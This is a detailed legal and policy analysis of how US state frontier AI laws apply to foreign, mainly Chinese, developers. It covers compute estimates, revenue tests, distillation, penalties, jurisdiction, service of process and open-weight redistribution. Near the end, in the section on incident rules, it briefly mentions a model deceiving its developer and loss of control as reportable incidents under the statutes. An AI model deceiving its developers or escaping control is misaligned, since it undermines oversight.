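A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the model, so the formula counts only the parameters that a token uses, called active parameters. The formula omits some computation, including part of the work of relating tokens to one another in long documents.

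Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so pretraining takes about 294 billion operations per token. To pass the threshold of 10^26 operations in pretraining alone, Mistral would have needed to train on about 340 trillion tokens, including any repeated text. That is more than nine times the 36 trillion tokens in the largest training set that any developer in the table below reports for its model.

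The same calculation works for Chinese models whose developers have published both figures. The last column shows how many tokens a model of that size would need to reach 10^26.

| Model and release date | Active parameters, billion | Training tokens, trillion | Pretraining compute | Share of 10^26 | Tokens needed, trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | 49 | 32 | 9.4 × 10^24 | 9.4% | 340 |
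| GLM-5 (Zhipu), February 2026 | 40 | 28.5 | 6.8 × 10^24 | 6.8% | 417 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot), January 2026 | 32 | 30.5 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 5.9% | 521 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba), April 2025 | 22 | 36 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 4.8% | 758 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi), December 2025 | 15 | 27 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.4% | 1,111 |

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens in 2025, then trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images to make K2.5. The statutes count the compute used to modify "a preceding foundation model", so K2.5's total includes both stages even though the model has a new name.

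Reinforcement learning adds to these totals, and developers rarely publish how much. The model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model to favour the successful ones. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter per token, and training on it takes about six. At those rates, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have needed roughly 230 trillion tokens of its own attempts to get from 9.4 × 10^24 to the threshold. DeepSeek reported that for an earlier model, V3.2, the compute budget for all training after pretraining was a little over 10 percent of the pretraining compute. For V4-Pro to reach the threshold, that budget would have had to be more than nine times the pretraining compute.

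The statutes don't fully specify which compute counts toward a developer's total. "Computing for" reinforcement learning seems broad enough to include generating the model's attempts, which in some systems takes more compute than training on them. The statutes don't mention abandoned runs, small experiments or the compute used to generate synthetic training data with another model. They also don't specify whose total includes the original run when one company modifies another's model. An Illinois draft posted on the General Assembly website would have treated an unaffiliated company that modified a frontier model as a frontier developer only if the company met the definition for the modified version, but legislators left that clause out of the final act.

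### How certain the estimates are

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3.4 × 10^24 operations. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24, based on 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The two figures are close because DeepSeek published those counts. Epoch grades its estimates by confidence. It expects those in the top grade to be right within a factor of three, those in the middle grade within a factor of ten, and speculative ones within a factor of thirty.

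Even if the estimates in the table were too low by a factor of three, no model would reach the threshold. The closest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would rise to about 2.8 × 10^25. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for developers that publish neither parameter nor token counts, including the leading American companies, because Epoch has to estimate their compute from hardware, training time or spending. Epoch put Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. If that were three times too high, the true figure would be about 1.7 × 10^26, still above the threshold. If the error could be as large as a factor of ten, the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25, and an outsider could not be sure that the model met the threshold.

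Some Chinese models are opaque in the same way. Alibaba disclosed in 2025 that Qwen3-Max, whose weights it did not release, had more than a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but it did not disclose how many parameters were active. Training would have passed the 10^26 threshold if each token used about 463 billion parameters, nearly half the disclosed minimum. That is far more than the open-weight models above use, so Qwen3-Max was probably below the threshold, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm this.

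All five companies have released newer models since those in the table, and their compute totals are rising. Because the threshold is fixed, a developer that keeps scaling up will eventually cross it. DeepSeek's pretraining compute grew nearly threefold in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro. At that rate, it would reach the 10^26 threshold in about 2029. This estimate is based on only two models, and one very large training run would bring the date forward, while a shortage of advanced chips could delay it.

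### The revenue test and affiliates

The revenue test determines which frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework and can be fined if they don't. It counts the gross revenue of the developer and all its affiliates in the previous calendar year, from any business in any country. Money from investors is not revenue, so a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing can train a frontier model without becoming a large developer.

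Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi all far exceed the revenue threshold. Xiaomi, the smallest of the four, took in about $50 billion in 2024, mostly from phones, appliances and cars, which is about a hundred times the threshold. Putting the AI laboratory in a small subsidiary would not keep any of them below it, because affiliates' revenue counts, and an affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. Each company would owe the full set of duties as soon as it began a covered training run above 10^26 operations.

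The specialist laboratories are smaller. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, reported 2024 revenue of about 312 million yuan (a little over $40 million). Moonshot is private and publishes no accounts, but press estimates put its 2025 revenue well below $500 million. Alibaba has held a large minority stake in Moonshot, and if that stake amounted to control, Alibaba's revenue would count as Moonshot's. None of the three statutes defines control, but a minority shareholder does not usually have it without special voting or board rights.

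Mistral is closer to the revenue threshold. Early in 2026, its chief executive said its annualised revenue was more than $400 million and that he expected it to exceed a billion euros within the year. An annualised figure multiplies a recent month's sales by twelve, so a growing company's revenue for the previous calendar year is lower. Mistral was therefore probably below the threshold for 2026 and could be above it for 2027. Even then, it would have duties under these laws only if it also trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

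DeepSeek looks small on its own, but its affiliates' revenue might make it a large developer. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund business that funded DeepSeek's early work. Companies under common control are affiliates, so High-Flyer's revenue counts towards DeepSeek's. Press reports have put the assets that High-Flyer manages at around $10 billion. A manager of that size that charged a 1 percent annual fee and kept 20 percent of investment gains would collect $500 million in a year when its funds rose by 20 percent. Under the statutory text, whether DeepSeek is large, and therefore has to publish a safety framework, might depend on how the Chinese stock market performed in a given year.

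### Distillation

A company can get much of a frontier model's ability without a frontier training run through distillation, which means using a stronger "teacher" model to train a weaker "student". The company may ask the teacher thousands or millions of questions and train the student to produce answers like the teacher's. If those answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student can also learn how to work through problems.

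Distillation escapes a compute count because the value of the teacher model's answers comes from the teacher's training, which the statutes do not count toward the student's total. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, a generous assumption, the total would be 80 billion tokens. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on all of them once would take about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, or 0.015 percent of the threshold.

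New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models in 2025. One version of its bill, on the New York State Senate website, had a two-part definition of a frontier model. The first part covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute. The second covered models distilled from one of those, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The bill's original print, also on the Senate website, defined distillation broadly enough to include training on a larger model's outputs, so a developer would not have needed access to the larger model's weights to meet that definition.

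The New York bill's distillation clause could have reached Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, just over the bill's minimum. But New York would have had to prove that DeepSeek had distilled a qualifying model into V3, which an outsider could hardly do from the finished weights. V3 would also have had to be smaller than that model and have similar or equivalent capabilities. The bill's original version counted a company as a "large developer" only if it had spent more than $100 million on compute, so a laboratory that really did train cheaply might not have qualified.

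The amending act, which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), removed the clause and adopted definitions close to California's. MultiState confirms that the final version leaves out distilled models. The act also dropped the $100 million cost test, so any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations now counts, whatever its training cost. A distilled model still counts in all three states if its own training passes the threshold, but developers distill models mainly to avoid using that much compute.

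### Whether compute is the right measure

Legislators chose a compute threshold partly to exempt most companies. The California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes the act as much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and as aimed at developers that use an extraordinarily high amount of compute. A compute threshold also lets a company tell before training whether it will be covered, because it plans its budget of chips and time in advance. Capability tests come later, and a developer can run them badly or train for them. A small company rarely crosses the 10^26 threshold by accident, because a run of that size costs at least tens of millions of dollars.

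In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter because more compute has generally produced more capable models and regulators can measure compute more easily than danger. They don't think compute alone should determine which safeguards a model needs. The state laws roughly follow this advice, since the threshold determines which developers must assess their models and the assessment is supposed to show how dangerous each model is. However, the laws don't require an assessment of a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

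Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for laws to rely on it this heavily. Better data and training methods let small models outperform larger, older ones. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly five to fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, a result that took 10^26 operations at the start of 2026 would take a quarter as many by May 2027. Developers can also let a model work longer on each question after release, which may improve its answers without adding to its training compute.

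Even the leading American companies do not always use more compute for each new model. Epoch argued in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because improving the later stages of training had become a better use of its chips. Such a company remains a frontier developer because of its earlier model, but it has no statutory duty to publish a transparency report on the newer, more capable model if that model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

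The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or reach justify this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining used 9.4 × 10^24 operations, just below that threshold, and later training equal to 7 percent of that amount would have put the model above it. Lowering the state threshold to the same level would cover, or nearly cover, the largest Chinese open-weight models. It would also cover many models well behind the frontier, whose developers California's legislators said they wanted to spare. Letting a state agency designate models by capability would be more precise, but the agency would have to test the models, and a company could not know before training whether it would be covered.

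SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and to recommend any changes to the legislature. The department must consider federal and international thresholds and hear from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also consider whether a developer can work out before training if the definitions cover it, how complicated that is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

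Those criteria favour a simple numerical threshold over a rule on distillation, because outsiders usually can't check which outputs a developer trained on, even though the developer may know. But the department must also try to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and a distilled model can be near the frontier in ability while using a twentieth of the compute. The legislature anticipated this problem, acknowledging in its findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

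The department can only recommend changes, so even if it concludes that 10^26 misses a dangerous class of models, the threshold will not change until the legislature passes another bill. New York's and Illinois's offices will also suggest updates to their acts in annual reports, starting in 2028 for New York and 2029 for Illinois. Illinois must also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. From 2027, that list will show which companies accept that they are covered, though a company missing from it may be below a threshold, outside the state or ignoring the law.

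## Suing and penalising a developer based abroad

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, belongs to a group with more than $500 million in revenue, sells access to customers in California and New York, and publishes no safety framework. From 1 January 2027 it would be breaking the law in both states. To collect a penalty, an attorney general would need a court with jurisdiction over the company, a lawful way to serve the complaint, and company money or property that the state can reach after winning.

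### The penalties

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties, and only against a large frontier developer. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps California's penalty at $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. A developer risks a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* adds failure to commission the annual audit to this list.

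| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Operating without a disclosure statement | No such filing | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees |
| Who imposes the daily penalty | Not applicable | Office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency |
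| Express power to bar a model from the state | None | None | None |

A foreign start-up below the revenue threshold could therefore ignore its duty to report incidents without owing a fine under any of the three acts.

The penalties are small for the companies that do face them. According to the California State Assembly analysis, changes to SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A single penalty at the current maximum is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

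The total could be higher if a court found many violations, and none of the statutes defines what counts as one. A developer that goes a year without a framework may have committed one violation, or one for each day or each model. California's courts have sometimes counted many. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, they treated misleading written communications as separate violations, and in 2022 an appeals court left Johnson & Johnson owing about $302 million under laws with a maximum of $2,500 per violation. But a developer that has published nothing has no misleading communications to count. It could also point out that when legislators in New York and Illinois wanted a penalty to grow daily, they wrote that into the section on filings.

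An attorney general can add claims under older laws. States that have sued AI companies have generally relied on consumer protection laws, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). These laws have no compute threshold, so a state could use them against a Chinese laboratory whose models are too small to be covered by the frontier acts, for example if it misled customers about safety.

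On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and give technical help to other investigators (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026). According to Legal 500's article, the office was still hiring lawyers for the unit.

### Operating in New York without a filing

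The disclosure statement that New York and Illinois require comes closer than anything else in the three laws to a condition of market access. New York has opened an online portal for these filings, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the Department of Financial Services (DFS) has told large developers to register by 1 January 2027.

The penalty for operating without a statement is mild. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the DFS office can, after notice and a hearing, charge a developer $1,000 for each day without one, plus the developer's unpaid share of running costs. A full year would come to $365,000 before those costs. The attorney general might also argue that a missing statement counts as a failure to transmit a document, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The act gives this reading some support, because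 the daily penalty applies in addition to any other.

DFS can refuse or revoke the licences of cryptocurrency businesses, but the RAISE Act gives it no comparable power over AI developers. It can't reject a properly completed statement or order a model off the market under the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority broad, and the office could use it to demand more information from registrants. However, an agency normally can't use regulation to create a sanction that the legislature didn't authorise. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

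New York may still be able to bar a model through an older law. Section 63(12) of its Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly or persistently acting illegally in the state. The RAISE Act preserves remedies under existing law, so deploying a model without a filing could count as the illegal act. A developer would reply that the legislature chose a daily fine and a court should not replace it with a ban. No court has ruled on this question.

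The attorney general has used this power against unregistered foreign companies. In 2023 she sued two cryptocurrency exchanges, CoinEx, based in Hong Kong, and KuCoin, based in the Seychelles, for doing business in New York without registering under the state's securities laws. Her staff had opened accounts from computers in New York to show that the exchanges accepted customers there. CoinEx agreed to pay about $1.7 million and KuCoin about $22 million, mostly in refunds to customers, and both agreed to stop serving New Yorkers. These cases show that New York can force an unregistered foreign company out of its market. But the state's securities laws are much older and stronger than the RAISE Act, and an exchange that holds customers' money has more to fear from American authorities than a company that offers a chatbot.

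SB 53 has no filing requirement to enforce, and National Law Review's account of the act mentions only injunctions that whistleblowers can seek. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general seek an injunction against any unlawful business practice, which could include a breach of SB 53. A judge might order the developer to publish its framework. An order to stop selling until it did so would be a bigger step, because SB 53 doesn't make publication a condition of sale.

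### Whether the court has power over the company

A court must have personal jurisdiction over a developer before it can order any of this. Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* predicts that California will apply SB 53 to companies that sell AI products in the state, as it applies other laws to businesses with sufficient contacts there. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the statutes cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois; however, access alone does not give a court jurisdiction over the developer.

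The Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deprive anyone of property without due process of law, limits when a state's courts can hear a claim against a company based elsewhere. A company can face almost any claim where it is "at home", usually where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. Elsewhere, the state must show that the company deliberately dealt with the state, that the claim arises from or relates to those dealings, and that a trial there would be fair. California and Illinois let their courts exercise jurisdiction as far as the Constitution allows. New York's statute is somewhat narrower and lists the acts that qualify, such as transacting business in the state.

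Selling to Americans in general may not give a particular state's courts jurisdiction over a foreign company. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a worker in New Jersey injured his hand in a metal-shearing machine that an English manufacturer had sold through an independent distributor in Ohio. The Supreme Court held that New Jersey had no jurisdiction over the manufacturer, which had sought American customers but had not targeted New Jersey in particular.

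A state has its strongest case for jurisdiction when a developer sells businesses there access to its model through an API. The developer opens an account for a business in San Jose, for example, knows its billing address and charges it every month. In *NBA Properties v. HANWJH* (2022), a federal appeals court upheld jurisdiction based on much less contact. A Chinese online retailer had offered counterfeit basketball shorts for delivery to Illinois and shipped one pair there, to the plaintiff's investigator. An AI developer with hundreds of paying customers in Illinois could hardly deny dealing with the state.

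The developer could still argue that the lawsuit is unrelated to those sales. The framework it failed to write concerns tests and security in Hangzhou, and its customers may have received the service they paid for. But in *Ford Motor v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a claim must relate to a company's business in the state but need not result from it. A claim over a missing transparency report easily meets this test, because the duty to publish one begins when the developer makes the model available. A claim over risks from a model that the developer uses only internally would be hard to relate to its business in the state.

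Free apps are more difficult because the developer may have no billing address for the user and earn nothing from them. The Ninth Circuit's April 2025 en banc decision in *Briskin v. Shopify* makes these cases easier for California. Brandon Briskin used his phone in California to buy clothes from a Californian retailer. Shopify, a Canadian company, processed the payment. He alleged that it also secretly installed tracking files on his phone and used his data to build a profile of him. Shopify replied that it treated shoppers everywhere alike and had not singled out California.

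Ten of the eleven judges sided with Briskin on jurisdiction. They held that a company can direct its conduct at a state without favouring that state over others, and that Shopify had done so by knowingly taking data from a device in California. Judge Consuelo Callahan dissented, objecting that jurisdiction would now follow a user's device wherever it went. The ruling binds federal courts in California and eight other western states. State courts in California, New York and Illinois may find it persuasive but need not follow it.

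A chatbot app that records a Californian's location and conversations looks much like Shopify's service. But Briskin sued over the data collection itself. If the state sued a developer for not publishing a framework, it would have to show how that failure related to the app's use in California, and *Briskin* is less useful for showing that.

Developers that release only weights have the best defence. A laboratory can upload a file once to a hosting site and never learn who downloads it or where. The California Supreme Court considered a similar situation in *Pavlovich v. Superior Court* (2002), in which a programmer had posted code for unscrambling DVDs on a website. He knew it might harm the film industry in California but had no other dealings with the state, and the court held four to three that California had no jurisdiction over him. A laboratory that also courted Californian companies,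 sold them support or collected licence fees would be in a weaker position than Pavlovich.

Filing New York's disclosure statement would make jurisdiction easier to prove, because a developer would normally file only if it was developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. This gives a foreign developer a small reason not to file. The act doesn't treat filing as consent to be sued in the state on any claim. New York might be able to add that condition, because the Supreme Court held in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023) that Pennsylvania could require such consent from companies registering to do business there.

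### Why federal law reaches further

A federal court hearing a claim under SB 53 normally has no more power over the defendant than a state court in the same state. Claims under federal statutes are different, as *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025) shows. American victims of attacks in Israel and their families sued the PLO and the Palestinian Authority. Congress had passed a law that treated both organisations as consenting to American jurisdiction if they paid attackers' families or continued certain activities in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent.

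Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Fourteenth Amendment limits state courts partly to protect states from one another. An Illinois court that claims too much jurisdiction intrudes on Indiana's authority as well as the defendant's rights. The Fifth Amendment doesn't raise that problem because it governs federal power, and the federal government also has authority over foreign affairs that no state has. The Court left open how far Congress could extend federal courts' jurisdiction, and it relied partly on the law's close connection to American foreign policy.

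*Fuld* suggests that Congress could write a federal frontier AI law that reached a developer with few contacts in any one state, but it does not help a state suing under its own AI act. A federal procedural rule already lets courts add up a foreign defendant's contacts with the whole country if the claim arises under federal law and no single state has jurisdiction. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* reports that New York's attorney general has said she will use a federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, against hacking and unauthorised access. That law could help if a foreign developer's agent broke into New York's computers, but not if the developer's framework was missing.

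### Delivering the complaint

The state must formally give the defendant the complaint, a step called service. For a company in China, the state usually does this through the Hague Service Convention, a 1965 treaty that both China and the United States have joined. The state translates the documents into Chinese and sends them to China's Ministry of Justice, which passes them to a Chinese court for delivery. This often takes many months and sometimes more than a year.

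Some countries let foreign plaintiffs skip this process and send documents by post. China has objected to that part of the treaty and to the part that would let plaintiffs' own representatives deliver documents through local officials. Whether these objections also rule out email is disputed. Some federal judges have let plaintiffs email the documents to Chinese companies, but a judge in Manhattan refused in *Smart Study v. Acuteye-US* (2022), holding that the treaty did not permit it.

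China can decline a request that it thinks would infringe its sovereignty or security. It might also argue that the treaty covers only civil or commercial matters and that a state's action for a regulatory penalty is neither. If the ministry doesn't answer, the treaty lets an American judge enter a default judgment after at least six months, provided the state has made every reasonable effort to get confirmation of service.

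An American subsidiary can make it unnecessary to serve papers abroad. In *Volkswagenwerk v. Schlunk* (1988), Illinois law treated Volkswagen's American subsidiary as its German parent's agent for receiving legal papers. The Supreme Court held that the treaty did not apply, because the plaintiff had completed service without sending anything abroad. In 2009, a California appeals court allowed service on the Japanese company Yamaha through its American subsidiary. A state could therefore probably serve Alibaba, which has American subsidiaries, more easily than DeepSeek, which has no known office in the country.

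The contacts named in New York's disclosure statement don't fully solve the problem, because the act makes them responsible for answering official inquiries, not for accepting lawsuits. DFS can decide what else the statement must contain, so it could ask foreign developers to name an agent in New York to accept lawsuits.

The attorney general can easily show that a framework is missing, but must also prove that the developer passed the compute and revenue thresholds. The training records may be in China, where the Data Security Law forbids companies from giving locally stored data to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. An American judge can still order the company to produce the records and penalise it for refusing, but this puts little pressure on a company that never appears in court.

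### Collecting the money

A company that ignores the lawsuit will probably lose by default. It can still dispute jurisdiction when the state tries to collect, because a judgment is void if the court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant.

A Chinese court would almost certainly not collect the penalty for California. China and the United States have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments. Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments on the basis of reciprocity, starting in 2017, when a court in Wuhan recognised a Los Angeles judgment of about $150,000 in a private dispute over shares. But courts in most countries refuse to collect another government's fines. California's own statute on foreign judgments excludes fines and penalties, so a Chinese court could refuse California's request on the same basis.

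European regulators have met this obstacle with a US company. Several European privacy authorities have fined Clearview AI, a facial recognition company in New York, including a €30.5 million fine from the Dutch authority in 2024. Clearview said that it had no place of business in the EU and that the EU's privacy law did not apply to it. The Dutch authority began looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

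The state will therefore look for property in the United States. It could ask a court to seize a bank balance, or to order the developer's customers to pay their bills to the state instead. Much of the income from a phone app reaches its developer through Apple and Google, which are both based in California, so a state with a judgment there might collect the money before it leaves the country.

Collecting a fine in another state is less certain than collecting an ordinary debt. States must generally honour one another's judgments, but the Supreme Court has long recognised an exception for penalties. In *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance* (1888), the Court refused to help Wisconsin collect a fine from a New Orleans company that had failed to file annual statements with the state's insurance commissioner. Later decisions have narrowed that ruling without removing the exception. A foreign developer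 whose only American bank account is in Delaware could try to use the exception to resist a fine from New York.

An affiliate's revenue counts in deciding whether a developer is large, but this doesn't make the affiliate liable for the developer's penalties. If a Chinese parent trained the model, the state can't simply take an American subsidiary's bank balance. It would have to show that the two companies were not really separate, or seize the parent's shares in the subsidiary. A listing on the New York Stock Exchange doesn't give the state much to seize, since investors own the traded shares.

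### TikTok and DeepSeek

States have been able to pursue ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, through its large American operation. Its subsidiary TikTok Inc. is a California corporation with headquarters in Culver City, so states could serve it without the Hague process. Jurisdiction was still contested. A judge in Indiana dismissed the state's consumer protection claims in 2023, but an appeals court revived them a year later. It found that TikTok's dealings with users in Indiana were enough for jurisdiction, and that a user who trades personal data for videos enters a consumer transaction even without paying.

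In October 2024 thirteen more states and the District of Columbia, led by California and New York, sued TikTok over harm to children. A New Hampshire court allowed that state's similar suit to proceed in 2025. Such cases move slowly, and none of the states' suits had reached a verdict by January 2026, when ByteDance transferred much of TikTok's American business to a joint venture majority-owned by outside investors. Private plaintiffs had already shown that ByteDance would pay to protect that business. In 2022 a federal judge in Illinois approved a $92 million settlement of their privacy claims, some of which rested on the state's biometric privacy law.

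Montana's 2023 ban on TikTok would have imposed fines of $10,000 a day on TikTok and the app stores, but a federal judge blocked it on constitutional grounds before it took effect. The federal government had more success. In January 2025, Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American stores for several weeks under a federal law that exposed the stores to very large fines. The three AI acts place no duty on app stores.

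US states have taken less action against DeepSeek. In February 2025, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced an investigation into the company's privacy practices and notified it that it was violating the state's privacy law. He also demanded documents about the app from Apple and Google, which could not easily ignore the demand. The investigation had not led to a penalty against DeepSeek by the end of that year. Texas, New York and Virginia had also banned the app from government devices, which did not require a lawsuit.

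DeepSeek's dealings with foreign regulators give a better idea of how it might respond to a US state. When Italy's privacy authority asked in January 2025 how it handled data, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from the Italian app stores. South Korea's regulator got more cooperation the next month. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, suspended new downloads and changed its privacy policy before the app returned in April. In early 2026 it also settled a case with Italy's competition authority by promising clearer warnings that its answers might be wrong. DeepSeek seems willing to make easy changes when a government can interrupt its distribution. Italy and South Korea could do that through the app stores, but a US state would first have to persuade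 a judge.

### Expected penalty against the cost of compliance

How much these obstacles matter depends on what the developer has in the United States. In the earlier comparison of a developer's options, q stood for the probability of paying a penalty. It equals the chance that the state sues, times the chance that it then wins a valid judgment, times the chance that it then collects.

In a hypothetical example, two large foreign developers would each spend $3 million a year on a framework. Firm A earns little in the United States and keeps no assets there, while Firm B has subsidiaries, bank accounts and many customers there. Each commits three violations in a year, and the state seeks the maximum penalty each time. The probabilities and costs are invented.

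| | Firm A: little US revenue | Firm B: large US assets |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of complying | $3 million | $3 million |
| Chance that the state sues | 30% | 60% |
| Chance that it then wins a valid judgment | 50% | 80% |
| Chance that it then collects | 5% | 95% |
| Overall chance of paying | 0.75% | 45.6% |
| Expected penalty in California (3 × $1 million) | $22,500 | $1.4 million |
| Expected penalty in New York ($1 million + 2 × $3 million) | $52,500 | $3.2 million |
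| Expected penalty under SB 53's earlier maximum (3 × $10 million) | $225,000 | $13.7 million |

In this example, California's fines alone would be too small to make even Firm B comply, and New York's would be barely large enough. The earlier $10 million maximum would clearly be enough to make Firm B comply but would not change Firm A's decision. The three fines would have to total $400 million for Firm A's expected penalty to equal its cost of compliance.

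An order to stop selling would add much more to Firm B's expected loss than to Firm A's. Suppose a winning state could also get such an order for one year, the order would work 90 percent of the time, and Firm B earns $100 million a year in profit from customers in that state. The order would then add about $43 million to Firm B's expected loss. If Firm A's annual profit there were $2 million, the order would add only $270,000 to its expected loss.

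Firm A might take the fine more seriously if it planned to expand into New York. A New York money judgment lasts for 20 years and generally earns interest at 9 percent a year, so the state could still collect an old fine from a company that later opened an office in Manhattan. If Firm A expected to open one five years after the judgment, and this raised the state's chance of collecting to 60 percent, its expected penalty in New York would be about $0.9 million with interest. That is 17 times the original figure but still less than a third of the cost of complying for one year.

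## Open-weight models that arrive without their developer

Fines and sales bans put pressure on a foreign developer that has customers in the state, but Chinese laboratories often reach Californians without selling them anything. They post a model's weights online, and American companies run the model and build products on it. Those companies have offices and bank accounts that a state can reach, but the three frontier AI acts place almost all their duties on whoever trained the model.

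### From a Beijing laboratory to a San Francisco product

Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes an AI coding tool, released its Composer 2 model in March 2026. Users soon found signs that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model, and Cursor confirmed this. Moonshot had posted K2.5 on Hugging Face, a New York company that runs the largest public repository of AI models. Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a California company that rents out computers for running and retraining open models. Cursor then trained the model further and sold the result to its subscribers.

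| Step | Who earns money | Where that party is | Duty under the three acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Nobody directly | China | Full duties if the laboratory is a large frontier developer, fewer if it is a small one |
| Storage and download | Repository, from subscriptions and computing services | New York | No clear duty |
| Paid hosting | Cloud company, usually per token | Mostly California and Washington | None for hosting alone |
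| Fine-tuning | Company that adapts the model | Often California | Only if it becomes a frontier developer |
| Sale | Company that sells the product | Often California | None for selling alone |

Moonshot earns no fee when someone downloads K2.5, but posting weights probably still counts as deployment. Moonshot would then owe a transparency report on any future Kimi model that passed 10^26 operations. Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a model card can serve as the report, and laboratories already write one for most models they upload. The card would need a few additions, such as a way to contact the developer, and Moonshot would have to post it on its own website as well as on Hugging Face.

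The incident rules fit open-weight models less well. Weights can hardly be stolen when the licence lets anyone copy them. Deception counts only if the model deceives its own developer, so a copy that deceives a company in Oakland doesn't qualify. A death caused by loss of control would still count, but the 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer in Beijing may never learn of it. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, so a Californian host or customer could report one voluntarily.

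Hugging Face deploys models under the acts' definition, because it makes them available to other people, but it isn't a frontier developer unless it has trained a frontier model. New York's filing rules are less clear. Only large frontier developers have a duty to file, but the penalty clause in the New York State Senate text applies when "any person" deploys or operates "a large frontier model" in the state without a current filing, and the act never defines "large frontier model". Read alone, the clause could expose Hugging Face, or a bank running the model in Manhattan, to the $1,000 daily penalty. The better reading is narrower, because the penalty accrues for each day that an entity fails to file "as required by this section", and the section requires nothing of a repository or a bank. The Department of Financial Services could settle the point by regulation.

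Hosting companies earn more from open weights than repositories do. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all offered DeepSeek models to their cloud customers, and usually owe DeepSeek nothing. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025), found that Chinese developers had moved towards permissive licences. Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, both of which allow commercial use and redistribution. The original Kimi K2 licence adds a requirement that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue credit the model.

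Google is a frontier developer because it trains frontier models, though hosting them would not by itself make a company one. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before deploying "a new frontier model", without limiting the requirement to the developer's own models. If Google offered a Chinese model above the threshold, the law, read literally, could require Google to publish a report on it. Google would answer that the model was no longer new and that the report has to summarise assessments under a framework that covers only Google's models, and a court would probably agree.

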